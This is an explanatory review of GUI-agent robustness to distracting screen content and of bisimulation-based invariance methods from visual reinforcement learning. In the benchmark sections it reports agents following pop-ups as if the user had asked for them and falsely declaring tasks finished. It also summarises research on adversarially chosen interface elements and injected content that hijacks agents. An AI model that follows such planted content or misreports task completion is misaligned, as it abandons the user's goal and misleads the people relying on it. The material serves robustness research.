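# Can invariance methods from visual reinforcement learning make GUI agents ignore irrelevant content?

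## What would it mean for a GUI agent to ignore irrelevant content?

A GUI agent is a model that carries out a written instruction by clicking, typing and scrolling in a graphical interface. The screens it works on contain a lot of content unrelated to the instruction, such as advertisements, cookie notices and recommendations. Content the agent does not need for its current task is a distractor, and distractors can make an agent fail at a task it would otherwise complete.

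Researchers in visual reinforcement learning worked on this problem earlier. In their field, control agents, mostly simulated robots, learn by trial and error to act from camera images. Researchers have played videos behind the robot and developed several ways to make the agent act as if the video were absent. Whether those methods carry over to screens depends on what "ignore" means, and the word can refer to several requirements that are easy to confuse.

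Which content is irrelevant depends on the agent's instruction, even when the screen is identical. For example, a page in an online shop might show a laptop with its price, a delivery date and a Buy button at pixel (900, 420), below a newsletter banner with a Sign up button at (1100, 90). If the instruction is "buy the laptop", the price and delivery date are relevant and the banner is a distractor. The banner becomes the target if the instruction is "sign up for the newsletter", and the price and delivery date become distractors.

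### What the agent receives and what it returns

GUI agents usually take a screenshot as input. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 tasks across desktops, phones and the web, captures the whole screen at every step, by default at 1920 by 1080 pixels on a desktop. Other agents get text, alone or with an image. The text may be the page's code (HTML, or the DOM, the tree of elements that a browser builds from it) or the accessibility tree, a structured description of the screen that operating systems and browsers produce for assistive software such as screen readers. Each entry in that tree gives an element's type, visible text, state and the rectangle it occupies on the screen.

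Text descriptions of a screen are compact, but the survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026) describes them as often incomplete, noisy or mismatched with the rendered screen. In *GUICrafter*, Fan et al. (2026) give inconsistency, volatility and limited scalability as reasons for the field's move towards screenshots. Neither format removes distractors by itself. The newsletter banner appears as pixels in a screenshot and as an entry with the words "Sign up" in an accessibility tree.

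The agent responds with an action. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for letting the model Claude operate a desktop, lists 17 commands, including left click, which takes a pair of coordinates, type, which takes a string of text, and scroll, which takes a direction. The coordinates are measured in pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot. A surrounding program executes each command and returns the result, often with a new screenshot, and the loop repeats until the model issues no more commands. Shen and colleagues use a script to score only the final state of the machine, such as what is in the cart or what the exported file contains, and give no credit for resembling a reference sequence of actions. The best agent they tested, Claude Opus 5.5, completes 68.5% of the tasks, while people complete 77.3%.

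Most GUI agents begin as a vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of images and text. Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts the model to reproduce recorded demonstrations, so that given a screen and an instruction, it outputs the click that a person made. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so developers often use low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. This method freezes the pretrained weights and trains pairs of thin matrices whose products are added to them as corrections. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a correction of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million for full fine-tuning.

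Reinforcement learning often comes next, and it judges attempts by their outcome. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model makes a group of attempts at the same prompt, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes high-scoring attempts more likely, with a penalty for drifting far from a reference model. For grounding, which is finding the screen element that an instruction refers to, the reward can simply be 1 for a click inside the target's box and 0 for a miss. If two clicks out of eight hit the Buy button, the mean is 0.25, so each hit scores about +1.73 and each miss about −0.58. If all eight hit or all eight miss, every reward equals the mean and the group gives no training signal.

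None of these procedures, as described, includes a term for distractors. A model learns to ignore the banner only to the extent that the banner happens not to help predict the right click on its training screens.

### A walker in front of a video

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from control research, which studies a simpler version of it. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) includes a simulated two-legged walker. The walker's state is everything that determines what happens next, here 18 numbers for the positions and velocities of its body. An action is six numbers that drive its joints. Each action leads to a new state and a reward, which in the walking task is higher when the torso is more upright and the walker moves forward faster. A decision problem like this, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action, is called a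 Markov decision process (MDP).

The agent might not have access to the state. It receives an observation, such as a camera image. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels contains 30,000 numbers, while the state has 18. A policy is a rule that maps observations to actions, or to probabilities over actions. The goal of learning is to find the policy with the largest expected return. The return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ..., where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is the discount factor. The discount factor is between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

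An agent's network usually has separate parts for different jobs. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) splits the network into an encoder, which turns the observation into an internal representation, and a policy head, which picks the action from that representation. The head receives only what the encoder passes on, so the encoder is a natural place to try to filter out distractors.

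A GUI agent fits the same scheme imperfectly. Its state includes files, databases and network conditions that no screenshot shows, so Hu and colleagues let the policy depend on the whole history of screens and actions. The reward is typically 1 at the end if the task is completed and 0 at every earlier step.

Now play a video behind the walker. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, gave this situation a formal model, the exogenous block MDP. The hidden state has a task part s and a noise part n, and the two evolve separately:

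p(s', n' | s, n, a) = p(s' | s, a) p(n' | n)

The primes mark the next time step and a is the action. The walker's next pose depends only on its present pose and the action, while the next video frame depends only on the present frame. In the version in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025), the reward depends only on s and a. For a looping video of N frames, n is the frame number, with n' = (n + 1) mod N.

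The word "block" adds a condition: no two hidden states can produce the same observation. An ideal encoder could then recover s exactly and drop n. (A single still image does not show velocities, which is one reason to stack consecutive frames into one observation. Hansen and Wang stack three.)

This kind of noise is awkward because it changes in regular ways. Efroni and colleagues imagine an agent walking through a park beside a duck pond. The ducks, the ripples and the sunlight change smoothly from moment to moment, so a method that learns by modelling how the image changes will model the ducks too. It may also treat every combination of a position on the path and an arrangement of ducks as a new situation. With 1,000 positions and 500 arrangements, it would then have 500,000 situations to learn about, when 1,000 would be enough.

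On the shop page, the split into s and n is unreliable because it depends on the instruction and because a click can change the irrelevant content.

### The control benchmarks

Most of this research uses tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, such as swinging up a pole, catching a ball in a cup, or making a simulated walker stand, walk or run. In nearly all of them, the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so scores run from 0 to 1,000. The suite is still a standard test. *V-Simba* (2026) uses 18 of its tasks, leaving out the easy group because those tasks have become too easy. The original suite, however, has no distractors. Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Distracting Control Suite* that every change in the original suite's images reflects a change in something relevant to the task, so the suite cannot measure whether an agent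 ignores irrelevant content.

Stone and colleagues' own suite adds random colours to all objects, natural videos to the background and shifts in camera position, without changing the physics. Experimenters can adjust the strength of each disturbance, and can hold it constant for an episode or let it change from frame to frame. Stone and colleagues then tested agents trained in the clean scene and measured how much disturbance made the best of them lose half their score. On a difficulty scale from 0 to 1, this happened at 0.6 for colours and 0.2 for the camera. For background videos it happened at less than a tenth of full strength, when the video was only a faint overlay on the original backdrop.

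Hansen and Wang's DMControl Generalization Benchmark tests whether an agent trained only in a clean, fixed scene can cope with visual changes it has never seen. Two of its four test sets randomise colours, at an easy and a hard level. A third replaces only the sky with a video, and the hardest replaces the entire background, including the floor. A good score is evidence of generalisation. In the Distracting Control Suite, agents may also train with the distractions, and if they do, a good score on the same videos can partly reflect familiarity with them.

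### Same representation, same action or same result

Suppose the shop changes the picture in its newsletter banner while the agent is buying the laptop. The strictest requirement is invariance of the representation, meaning that the encoder's output stays the same. Luo and colleagues define an exact form of this, which they call perfect denoising: two observations get the same representation if and only if they have the same task state. Without the "only if", a useless encoder that maps every image to zero would qualify.

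Real encoders only come near this, so Luo and colleagues also define a graded measure, the denoising factor:

(Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

Pos is the average distance between the representations of two observations that share a task state but differ in noise, and Neg is the average distance between the representations of two observations drawn at random. If Pos is 1 and Neg is 3, the factor is 0.5. A perfect encoder scores 1, and a value below 0 means noise changes the representation more than a random change of scene.

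A weaker requirement is that the action stay the same. An identical representation guarantees this if it is the policy's only input, but the action can also stay the same when the representation includes the whole banner, as long as the policy doesn't use that information. The weaker requirement seems more sensible for a GUI agent, because the same model has to read the banner when another user wants the newsletter. It isn't sufficient on its own, though, because an agent that clicks the top left corner of every screen would meet it without ever completing a purchase.

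Users care whether the task still succeeds. Control benchmarks measure this by return, and *OS-Omni* measures it by checking the final state. An agent can change its behaviour and still succeed, for example by closing the banner before buying the laptop. But an average success rate can hide instability. Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, therefore report a flip rate, the share of cases whose outcome changes between right and wrong when the input is perturbed. They rendered the same 390 web screens with altered styling, zoom or text size and asked models to find one element on each. When instructions located the target by its neighbours ("the button above X"), restyling the page flipped 21.5% of the outcomes for the model GTA1 but moved its average accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, because the new errors and new successes nearly cancelled out.

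### When the right click has to move

If the banner instead grows 80 pixels taller and pushes the product down, the Buy button moves from (900, 420) to (900, 500), and an agent that repeats its old click misses it. The agent's action should change in step with the page, a property called equivariance.

*Equivariant Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Nguyen, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) defines invariance as φ(gx) = φ(x) and equivariance as φ(gx) = gφ(x), where φ is a function and g is a transformation of its input x. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) treats invariance as the special case of equivariance in which the transformation does not change the output.

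A good agent needs invariance in its value estimates and equivariance in its choice of actions. Suppose that transforming states and actions together changes neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities, so that R(gs, ga) = R(s, a) and T(gs, ga, gs') = T(s, a, s'). Then the optimal value V, the return to expect from a state under the best policy, is invariant, meaning V(gs) = V(s), and at least one optimal policy π is equivariant, meaning π(gs) = gπ(s). *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sketches the argument. Since rewards and transitions match, each action in the original state is worth as much as its transformed counterpart in the transformed state, so transforming a best action gives another best action. Nguyen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for agents that observe only part of the state, as GUI agents do. When the banner on the shop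 page grows, the best agent's chance of completing the purchase stays the same, and its click moves down by 80 pixels.

The theorem is more a guide than a guarantee here, because Nguyen and colleagues work with rotations of a whole scene. When a web page reflows, some elements move and others stay in place. The Buy button may even move off the screen, in which case the right action is to scroll.

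This issue hardly arises in the control benchmarks, because a walker's action is a set of joint commands, which remain correct when the camera slides sideways. A GUI agent's click is a location in the image, so anyone who tests the agent on altered screens has to move the correct answer along with the picture. Wang and colleagues locate the target's box again after each change to the page. *GlassGround* (2026), which pairs screenshots with photographs of the same screen from a wearable camera, marks the target region separately in each image's coordinates.

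When the task is "buy the laptop", "ignore the banner" can reasonably be taken to mean that the agent clicks the Buy button whatever the banner displays and wherever it pushes the rest of the page. When the task is "sign up for the newsletter", the agent has to click the button in the banner, wherever it appears, and changes to the price or delivery date shouldn't affect the click. If an encoder had learned to erase banners because they are irrelevant to purchases, the agent couldn't find the sign-up button.

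## How much does irrelevant content disturb GUI agents, and which kinds do most harm?

An agent that fails to buy a laptop may have followed a newsletter banner, or it may be unable to use the page. *Caution for the Environment* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these failures. It divides each screen into content that is useful for the user's goal and distractions, which are irrelevant to the goal and may suggest a different one. It labels an action gold if it serves the goal, distracted if it follows a distraction, and invalid if it matches no action available on that screen.

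They then built 1,198 screens, each with a distraction. More than half (662) show a pop-up box on a shop's home page, where the action counted as correct is to close or decline it. The others have a fake entry among search results (250), an invented product among recommendations (176), or chat messages that recommend some other action (110). Ten models each chose one next action per screen.

GPT-4o did best, with 74.3% gold actions and 9.1% distracted ones. GLM-4v followed the distraction on 28.4% of the screens. SeeClick, which was trained specifically for interfaces, had the lowest distraction rate, 6.8%, but this is not much of an achievement because nearly half of its actions were invalid and only 31.8% were gold.

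These models are now old, and testing a single action can't show whether an agent would have noticed its mistake and gone back. Later benchmarks test agents on whole tasks.

### Whole tasks, with and without noise

The broadest of them is *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It has 207 tasks, of which 172 use saved copies of websites such as Google, the BBC and Amazon, and 35 use Android apps. Each task has a clean version and a version with added noise, and there are 42 types of noise. Wu and colleagues tested seven agent frameworks, the programs that surround a model and handle its screenshots, memory and clicks. Anthropic's framework ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and the other six on GPT-5.5. Newer models exist, including Claude Opus 5.5, which leads *OS-Omni*, so noise may harm today's best agents more or less than it harmed these.

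Each agent attempted the clean and noisy versions three times each, with at most ten steps per attempt. A task counted as solved if at least one of the three attempts succeeded (Pass@3). GPT-5.5 also judged the recordings, and it agreed with human judges about success in 94.4% of a sample. The main result is the relative loss, (clean − noisy) / clean.

All seven agents solved fewer tasks with noise, with relative losses from 13.8% to 78.6%. The strongest agent, Self-Operating Computer, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, a loss of about a sixth. WebVoyager fell from 31.3% to 17.9%. The two phone agents both solved 40.0% of tasks without noise, but with noise Mobile-Agent-E solved 25.7% and AppAgent 8.6%. AppAgent's relative loss was the largest, at 78.6%, but that figure is less reliable than it sounds because it comes from only 35 tasks, of which AppAgent solved 14 without noise and 3 with it.

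Pass@3 can also understate the harm from noise. Suppose attempts are independent and an agent succeeds on 80% of them without noise and 50% with it. Its chance of at least one success in three attempts falls from 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% to 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. The relative loss is about 12% under Pass@3 but 37.5% for single attempts, which is the figure that matters to someone who asks an agent once to buy a laptop.

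Safety scores also fell. Wu and colleagues list unsafe actions and consequences for each task and report the share of attempts that avoid all of them. Claude's agent dropped from 98.6% to 78.6%, and AppAgent from 100% to 54.3%. Part of this drop comes from the test's design. Some of the added elements send an agent that clicks them to a page reading "You are hijacked!", which counts as unsafe, and the clean version has no such elements. The safety scores therefore mainly measure how often agents click these elements, and are weaker evidence that noise makes agents less safe in general.

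### Appearance matters less than timing

The 42 types fall into four kinds, according to what they mainly interfere with.

| Kind of noise | Examples | Relative loss in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Slow loading, a jump to an unrelated page, an incoming call | 35.3% |
| Logical | Misleading, ambiguous or contradictory content | 26.7% |
| Behavioural | A CAPTCHA, menus that open only on hovering, sideways scrolling | 23.1% |
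| Visual | Changed fonts, blurring, an autoplaying video, a cookie banner | 16.0% |

A video playing behind a simulated walker corresponds only to the last and mildest kind, because it changes only the image. An incoming call that covers the app breaks the exogenous block MDP's assumption that noise never affects the task part of the state, because a tap that would have opened a menu now lands on the call screen. Slow loading also breaks it, because the usual click no longer brings up the next page in time. If an encoder removed the call perfectly from its representation, the agent would keep tapping at an app it couldn't reach. The agent needs to notice the call, decline it and continue the task.

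Even the visual kind is a mixture. It includes fonts and blurring, which an agent can look past, along with cookie banners and pop-ups, which it may have to close. Blurring and desaturating a page cost almost nothing, while embedding another web page in a frame wiped out every success. (With 207 tasks and 42 types, there are only about five tasks per type, so the figures for single types are rough.)

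Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, offer a cleaner separation. They applied nine disturbances to each of the 369 desktop tasks in the benchmark OSWorld, which makes 3,321 disturbed tasks. The best of the nine models they tested, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 24.2% of the clean tasks, and its results depended heavily on the disturbance:

| Disturbance | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 24.2% |
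| Marks scattered over the desktop | 23.3% |
| Subtitles from a media application | 22.8% |
| Accidental touch | 22.5% |
| Network error | 22.0% |
| Minimised application | 20.8% |
| Overlapping windows | 19.3% |
| Changed screen resolution | 11.7% |
| Login check | 10.5% |
| Pop-up windows | 10.3% |

The marks and subtitles are the nearest equivalent of the walker's video, because they lie on top of the screen and the agent can leave them alone. Each lowers the agent's success rate by about a point, while pop-ups, login checks and changes of resolution cut it by half or more. Sun and colleagues observed the agent clicking on pop-ups even when the pop-ups left the target fully visible, so obstruction doesn't fully explain the harm. The general-purpose commercial models in the study, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed at most 8.1% of the clean tasks, so their success rates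 had little room to fall.

In the same study, Sun and colleagues tried to reduce the harm by training UI-TARS-1.5-7B with GRPO on disturbed desktops and adding a second model to watch for unexpected changes. Success rose by 11.2 points with pop-ups and by 9.7 with login checks. It rose by a little under 4 points with marks and subtitles, about as much as on clean desktops, and by less than 1 when a changed resolution moved the buttons. The training tasks came from the benchmark itself, so familiarity may account for some of the improvement, but the large gains came where the agent had to respond to the disturbance.

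### When a visual change moves the target

On phones, changes in appearance seem much more harmful. *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 116 tasks from the AndroidWorld benchmark with one of 24 disturbances. State-level disturbances change how the screen looks, such as a dark theme, a different text size, a denser display or a rotation to landscape. Transition-level disturbances insert an unexpected screen, such as an advertisement or a permission request. Action-level disturbances delay or drop the agent's taps, or freeze the app.

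According to Liu and colleagues, irrelevant content lowered the success rates of eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters by between 13 and 36 percentage points. The upper end is doubtful because the clean scores for the two UI-TARS models come from their original paper rather than a matching run. The six GUI-Owl models, which were tested both with and without the irrelevant content, lost between 13.4 and 24.6 points.

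State-level changes did the largest and most even damage. When a new screen density or orientation moved a button, agents kept clicking where it would have been in the usual layout, in extreme cases dozens of times. This is a failure of equivariance, because the click should have moved with the button. Action-level disturbances did the least harm, since agents tend to repeat a tap when they see no change on the screen, which is the right response when a tap has been dropped.

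The disagreement with Wu and colleagues about visual noise is probably smaller than it looks. Many of their visual changes leave the target roughly where it was, while rotating a phone screen moves nearly everything. The models also differ, and GPT-5.5 may be better than a small open model at finding a button in an unfamiliar place. Under either explanation, "visual" is too broad a category, because it includes both changes that move the target and changes that don't.

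Interruptions had the most variable effect. GUI-Owl-1.5-4B lost only 2.3 points to transition-level disturbances, while GUI-Owl-1.5-2B lost 29.5. Some agents closed a pop-up at once, and others worked through its dialogue as though the user had asked for it. A third group, which had completed the same tasks on clean screens, closed the pop-up correctly but then failed by resuming at the wrong step, starting again or declaring the task finished. These agents had recognised the distractor, so better filtering of the screen might not have helped them.

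Liu and colleagues also had GUI-Owl-7B check itself for such failures before each action, with no further training. Failed tasks fell from 60 to 50 with disturbances and from 44 to 35 without them. The check helped about as much on clean screens, which suggests that some of the apparent sensitivity to noise is a general weakness at noticing errors.

### What the clutter means

Wording can disturb an agent even when nothing interrupts it or covers the target. In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) built six simple apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop, and gave seven agents 15 easy tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to a to-do list. They varied the apps in eight ways. Some versions had a different theme or font, and others had long, misleading or adversarial descriptions, or German text.

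Over more than 10,000 runs, the average success rate of one model, Kimi-VL, ranged from 4% to 63% depending on the version. The effects differed from model to model. A dark theme hurt UI-TARS, which works from screenshots alone, but didn't consistently hurt the others, and German text made some agents worse and some better. With long or adversarial descriptions, Qwen2.5-VL went to an app unrelated to its task in 40–45% of cases, compared with 3% in the default version.

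*Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searches for harmless interface elements that mislead agents. The procedure proposes several edits to a screenshot, pastes in ordinary-looking elements, keeps the combination that best misleads the model, and uses earlier failures to adjust the next proposals. Across five models, the selected elements misled the models up to 4.4 times as often as randomly injected ones. Elements found with one model also misled others. In one example, the 32-billion-parameter model EvoCUA-32B missed the option "English (SG)" when asked to choose that language.

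This is a worst case, not an estimate of everyday losses, because ordinary screens don't contain clutter chosen to defeat a particular model. But since selected elements do more harm than random ones, the amount of clutter is a poor guide to its harm. In *EVA*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues likewise find that the effect of deliberate attacks depends mainly on the meaning of the injected content and hardly on its position, size or colour. A button marked "Continue" offers a GUI agent a rival goal, unlike the disturbances the walker faces in the control benchmarks.

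### Does the page's text help?

Giving an agent a text list of the available actions, so that it no longer has to find them among pixels, can make it more distractible. Ma and colleagues gave each model such a list alongside the screenshot, without saying which actions were gold. The list made both the right and wrong buttons easier to find. On the pop-up screens, SeeClick's gold actions rose from 6.6% to 78.3%, because it had previously failed to produce a valid action, but nine of the ten models followed the distraction more often. GPT-4o's distracted actions rose from 6.5% to 26.0%, and its gold actions fell from 86.6% to 73.0%.

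The whole-task results show no clear advantage either. Under visual noise, Browser-Use, which receives the page's element tree as well as screenshots, lost 41.4% of its successes. Self-Operating Computer, which receives only screenshots, lost 10.1% with the same underlying model. OpenManus, which receives only messages and the text output of its tools, lost 6.2%. Wu and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory because the frameworks also differ in how they plan, act and recover. They suggest that structured text helps only while it matches what is on the screen and what the agent can click. For example, a transparent frame over a button can intercept the click while the text still lists the button.

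### How much of this is chance?

Agents can behave differently from run to run, even on the same page. In one August 2026 study of web agents, rerunning an unchanged condition altered 12–14% of task outcomes. Any change in behaviour attributed to irrelevant content has to be compared with this variation.

One prominent result in *RealGUINoise* lacks that comparison. Wu and colleagues measure how far an agent's path under noise departs from its clean path with an action difference rate:

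ADR = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of steps substituted, deleted and inserted to turn the clean path into the noisy one, and N is the length of the clean path. The mean ADR was 0.81 even when both attempts succeeded, or about eight edits for every ten clean steps. The study interprets this as instability that success rates don't show. But it doesn't report the ADR between clean runs, so we can't tell how much of the 0.81 would occur without noise. The three clean attempts at each task would be enough to calculate that baseline.

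ADR is an awkward measure of robustness. Closing a pop-up takes an extra step, so even an agent that handles the pop-up perfectly scores above zero. Self-Operating Computer had the highest average ADR, 1.34, but solved the most tasks under noise. AppAgent had the lowest, 0.79, and solved the fewest, possibly because it gave up early.

To separate the effect of the app from chance, Ullrich and colleagues repeat each task three times in every version of the apps and compare the spread of results within one fixed version with the spread across all versions. For Qwen2.5-VL, Kimi-VL and UI-TARS, the standard deviation across versions was more than twice as large. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples the variance, so if the spread within the fixed version is typical, differences between versions account for three quarters of the total variance. For these three models, the design and content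 of the app therefore affected results considerably more than chance did.

Losses in completed tasks are more reliable evidence than differences in paths, because chance changes go in both directions and mostly cancel in an average. If a rerun alters 13% of outcomes, with gains and losses equally likely, the typical net change over n tasks is about √(0.13n). For the 116 tasks of *AndroidReality*, this is about 4 tasks, or 3.3 percentage points. Although each task ran only once per condition, the smallest loss among the GUI-Owl models was 13.4 points, four times the typical chance change.

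Over the 369 tasks behind each disturbance in *AgentHijack*, the net result would typically change by about 7 tasks, or 1.9 points, by chance. This estimate is rough because the 13% rate behind it comes from other agents on other tasks. By this estimate, the 13.9 points that UI-TARS-1.5-7B lost to pop-ups are far too many to be chance. The 0.9 points it lost to marks and the 1.5 it lost to subtitles could be chance, so the disturbances most like a background video may not have harmed its performance at all.

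## How does bisimulation decide what to discard, and does it work in control tasks?

In a control task with a video background, nearly all of the image is irrelevant. In the 14 image-based tasks that Luo and colleagues used, irrelevant pixels fill from 92.6% of the image (for the walker) to 99.7% (for a small point that has to reach a target). An encoder can't pick out the relevant part by its size, or by its movement, since the video moves too. Bisimulation instead treats two observations as the same if they lead to the same rewards, now and later, whatever the agent does.

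### Same rewards, same futures

A bisimulation relation sorts states into groups. Two states may share a group only if, for each action, both have the same immediate reward and the same probability of moving into each group. Because these probabilities are for groups rather than single states, the relation can ignore the background. The next video frames may differ, as long as they belong to the same group.

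Many groupings satisfy these conditions, including the trivial one that gives every state its own group and discards nothing. The useful grouping is the coarsest, which merges states whenever the conditions allow it.

Exact groups are brittle, because a reward difference of 0.001 is enough to separate two states. A bisimulation metric instead measures how different they are:

d(x, y) = reward difference + γ × distance between next-state distributions

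The full definition takes the action a that makes this sum largest:

d(x, y) = maxₐ [ |R(x, a) − R(y, a)| + γ W(P(· | x, a), P(· | y, a)) ]

R is the reward, P is the distribution over next states, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Work is the amount of probability moved times the distance d between the two states it moves between. For example, say a standing walker and a lying walker are at distance 1. If one state leads to standing with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.5, and both otherwise lead to lying, then 0.3 of the probability has to move, and W is 0.3.

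The definition is recursive because d appears on both sides. One can compute it by setting all distances to zero and applying the formula repeatedly. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so the distances converge to a single solution.

A small example shows what the metric discards. A walker is either standing or lying, in front of either a beach or a street, so there are four possible observations. It gets a reward of 1 at each step when it is standing and 0 when it is lying. The actions "stand" and "lie" determine its posture at the next step, regardless of its current posture. The background switches between beach and street at every step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

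- **Standing at the beach and standing in the street.** The rewards are equal. After either action, the two walkers again share a posture and again have different backgrounds. If the distance is x, then x = 0 + 0.9x, and the only solution is x = 0.
- **Standing at the beach and lying at the beach.** The rewards differ by 1. After either action, both walkers have the same posture in front of the same street, so no difference remains. The distance is 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.

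A standing walker at the beach and a lying walker in the street are also at distance 1, because after one step they differ only in background. If the walkers could never change posture, their rewards would differ at every step, so the distance would satisfy d = 1 + 0.9d, which gives d = 10.

Luo and colleagues generalize the beach result by proving that, in any exogenous block MDP, two observations with the same task state are at distance 0. This holds because the two observations have the same reward, and their possible futures can be paired so that each pair also shares a task state. An encoder that reproduced the metric exactly would therefore denoise perfectly.

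### Turning the definition into a loss

The exact metric is impractical for images because it requires comparing every action and knowing the transition probabilities. In 2020 Pablo Samuel Castro proposed a version that is easier to compute, which compares only the average reward and next-state distribution under the agent's current policy. But this version no longer guarantees that the background is ignored. Luo and colleagues give a counterexample in which two actions are equally good in the long run but give different immediate rewards. An optimal policy could take one action in front of the beach and the other in front of the street, and the metric would then assign the two backgrounds a distance above 0. The guarantee holds if the policy already ignores the background, but the metric was supposed to help the policy do that.

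Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, used the policy-based metric to train an encoder. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), works as follows:

1. The agent acts and stores each step, consisting of an observation, an action, a reward and the next observation.
2. The training program draws a batch of stored steps and pairs each one with another at random.
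3. The encoder turns the two observations in a pair into vectors, zᵢ and zⱼ.
4. A learned transition model takes each vector and the stored action, and predicts the next vector as a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
5. The loss compares the distance between zᵢ and zⱼ with the distance that the bisimulation formula prescribes.

The loss is

J = ( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γW₂ )²

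where ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two vectors' entries. W₂ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance, which Zhang and colleagues chose because it has a simple formula for Gaussians:

W₂ = √( ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + ‖σᵢ − σⱼ‖² )

Suppose the two rewards are 1 and 0.2, the predicted means are (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.4), and the standard deviations are equal. Then W₂ is 0.5, and at γ = 0.99 the prescribed distance is 0.8 + 0.495 = 1.295. If the encoder has put the observations a distance of 2 apart, the loss is 0.705², or about 0.5, and training pulls them closer. The program treats the prescribed distance as fixed during this update, so the error changes the encoder only through zᵢ and zⱼ.

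The transition model then learns from the next observations the agent recorded. The policy learns through soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains a policy alongside an estimate of the return each action will bring. The encoder also learns from SAC's errors in estimating returns. Zhang and colleagues update the policy, encoder and transition model in turn, because a single combined loss was less stable.

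Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC) doesn't train its encoder to reconstruct the image. Many earlier methods did, so their encoders had to retain even irrelevant background, such as a beach. In tests with videos playing behind simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues found DBC substantially more robust than methods based on reconstruction or contrastive losses. In a driving simulator, it learned to disregard clouds, weather and the time of day.

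But DBC's loss departs from the theory in several ways. Its rewards come from stored steps, many produced by an older policy, and its transition model is only approximate. It also uses one distance measure for representations and a different one for predicted futures. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) points out that the proofs that a unique metric exists don't cover this combination.

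### Three attempts at a better distance

*MICo* (2021) removes the transition model and the search for the most efficient way to move probability. The future part of its formula is the distance between the representations of the next observations the agent recorded after x and y. This makes the distance easy to learn from samples. Adding it to several kinds of agent gave strong results on Atari games.

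The shortcut can overestimate distances when outcomes are random. Suppose a coin toss decides the walker's next posture, whatever it does. Two identical walkers have identical futures, so the Wasserstein distance between those futures is 0. But the shortcut compares the results of two separate coin tosses, which differ half the time. At γ = 0.9, the recursion gives a distance of 4.5 between two identical walkers and 5.5 between a standing and a lying walker, while the exact metric gives 0 and 1. To accommodate these distances, *MICo* uses the lengths of the vectors to represent an observation's distance to itself and the angle between vectors to represent the rest. The problem disappears if both the environment and the policy are deterministic.

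*SimSR* (Zang, Li and Wang, 2021) scales all vectors to length 1 and measures the distance between two vectors as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so every observation is at distance 0 from itself. It draws the next states from a learned transition model. The weakness is that this distance can't exceed 2, so it can't reproduce the distance of 10 between the walkers that could never change posture.

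RAP, which Jianda Chen and Sinno Pan introduced in 2022, corrects an error in the reward part of DBC's loss. If the policy varies its actions, two observations of the same state can bring different rewards by chance. Suppose each brings a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. Their expected rewards are equal, but the rewards in a random pair differ half the time, so DBC's loss pushes the two observations apart. The mean squared difference is 0.5, and each reward has a variance of 0.25. RAP estimates the variances and subtracts them, which leaves 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, the squared difference between the expected rewards.

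### Before the first reward

All of these methods use rewards to determine what is relevant, so rare rewards are a problem for them. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove that no distance under the policy-based metric can exceed the largest difference in expected reward divided by 1 − γ. Before the agent has found any reward, that difference is 0, so every distance is 0. An encoder that maps all images to a single point then satisfies the metric perfectly.

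This collapse can sustain itself. A policy that uses a collapsed encoder can't tell situations apart, so it is less likely to find the reward that would separate them. In theory, the original metric avoids this problem because it takes a maximum over all actions, so it also counts rewards that the current policy never reaches.

Even after the agent finds a reward, discounting gives distant consequences little weight. A difference that doesn't change the reward until 50 steps later has a weight of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, at γ = 0.9, and about 0.6 at γ = 0.99. A higher discount factor therefore helps a lot with distant consequences, but it doesn't help at all before the agent finds its first reward.

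GUI agents are in this position because they typically earn a reward only for completing the task. A page with the laptop in the cart and a page with an empty cart both give a reward of 0. Until the agent completes a purchase in training, the metric treats the two pages as equivalent. Earlier training probably lets a vision-language model tell them apart, but a bisimulation loss would push their representations together.

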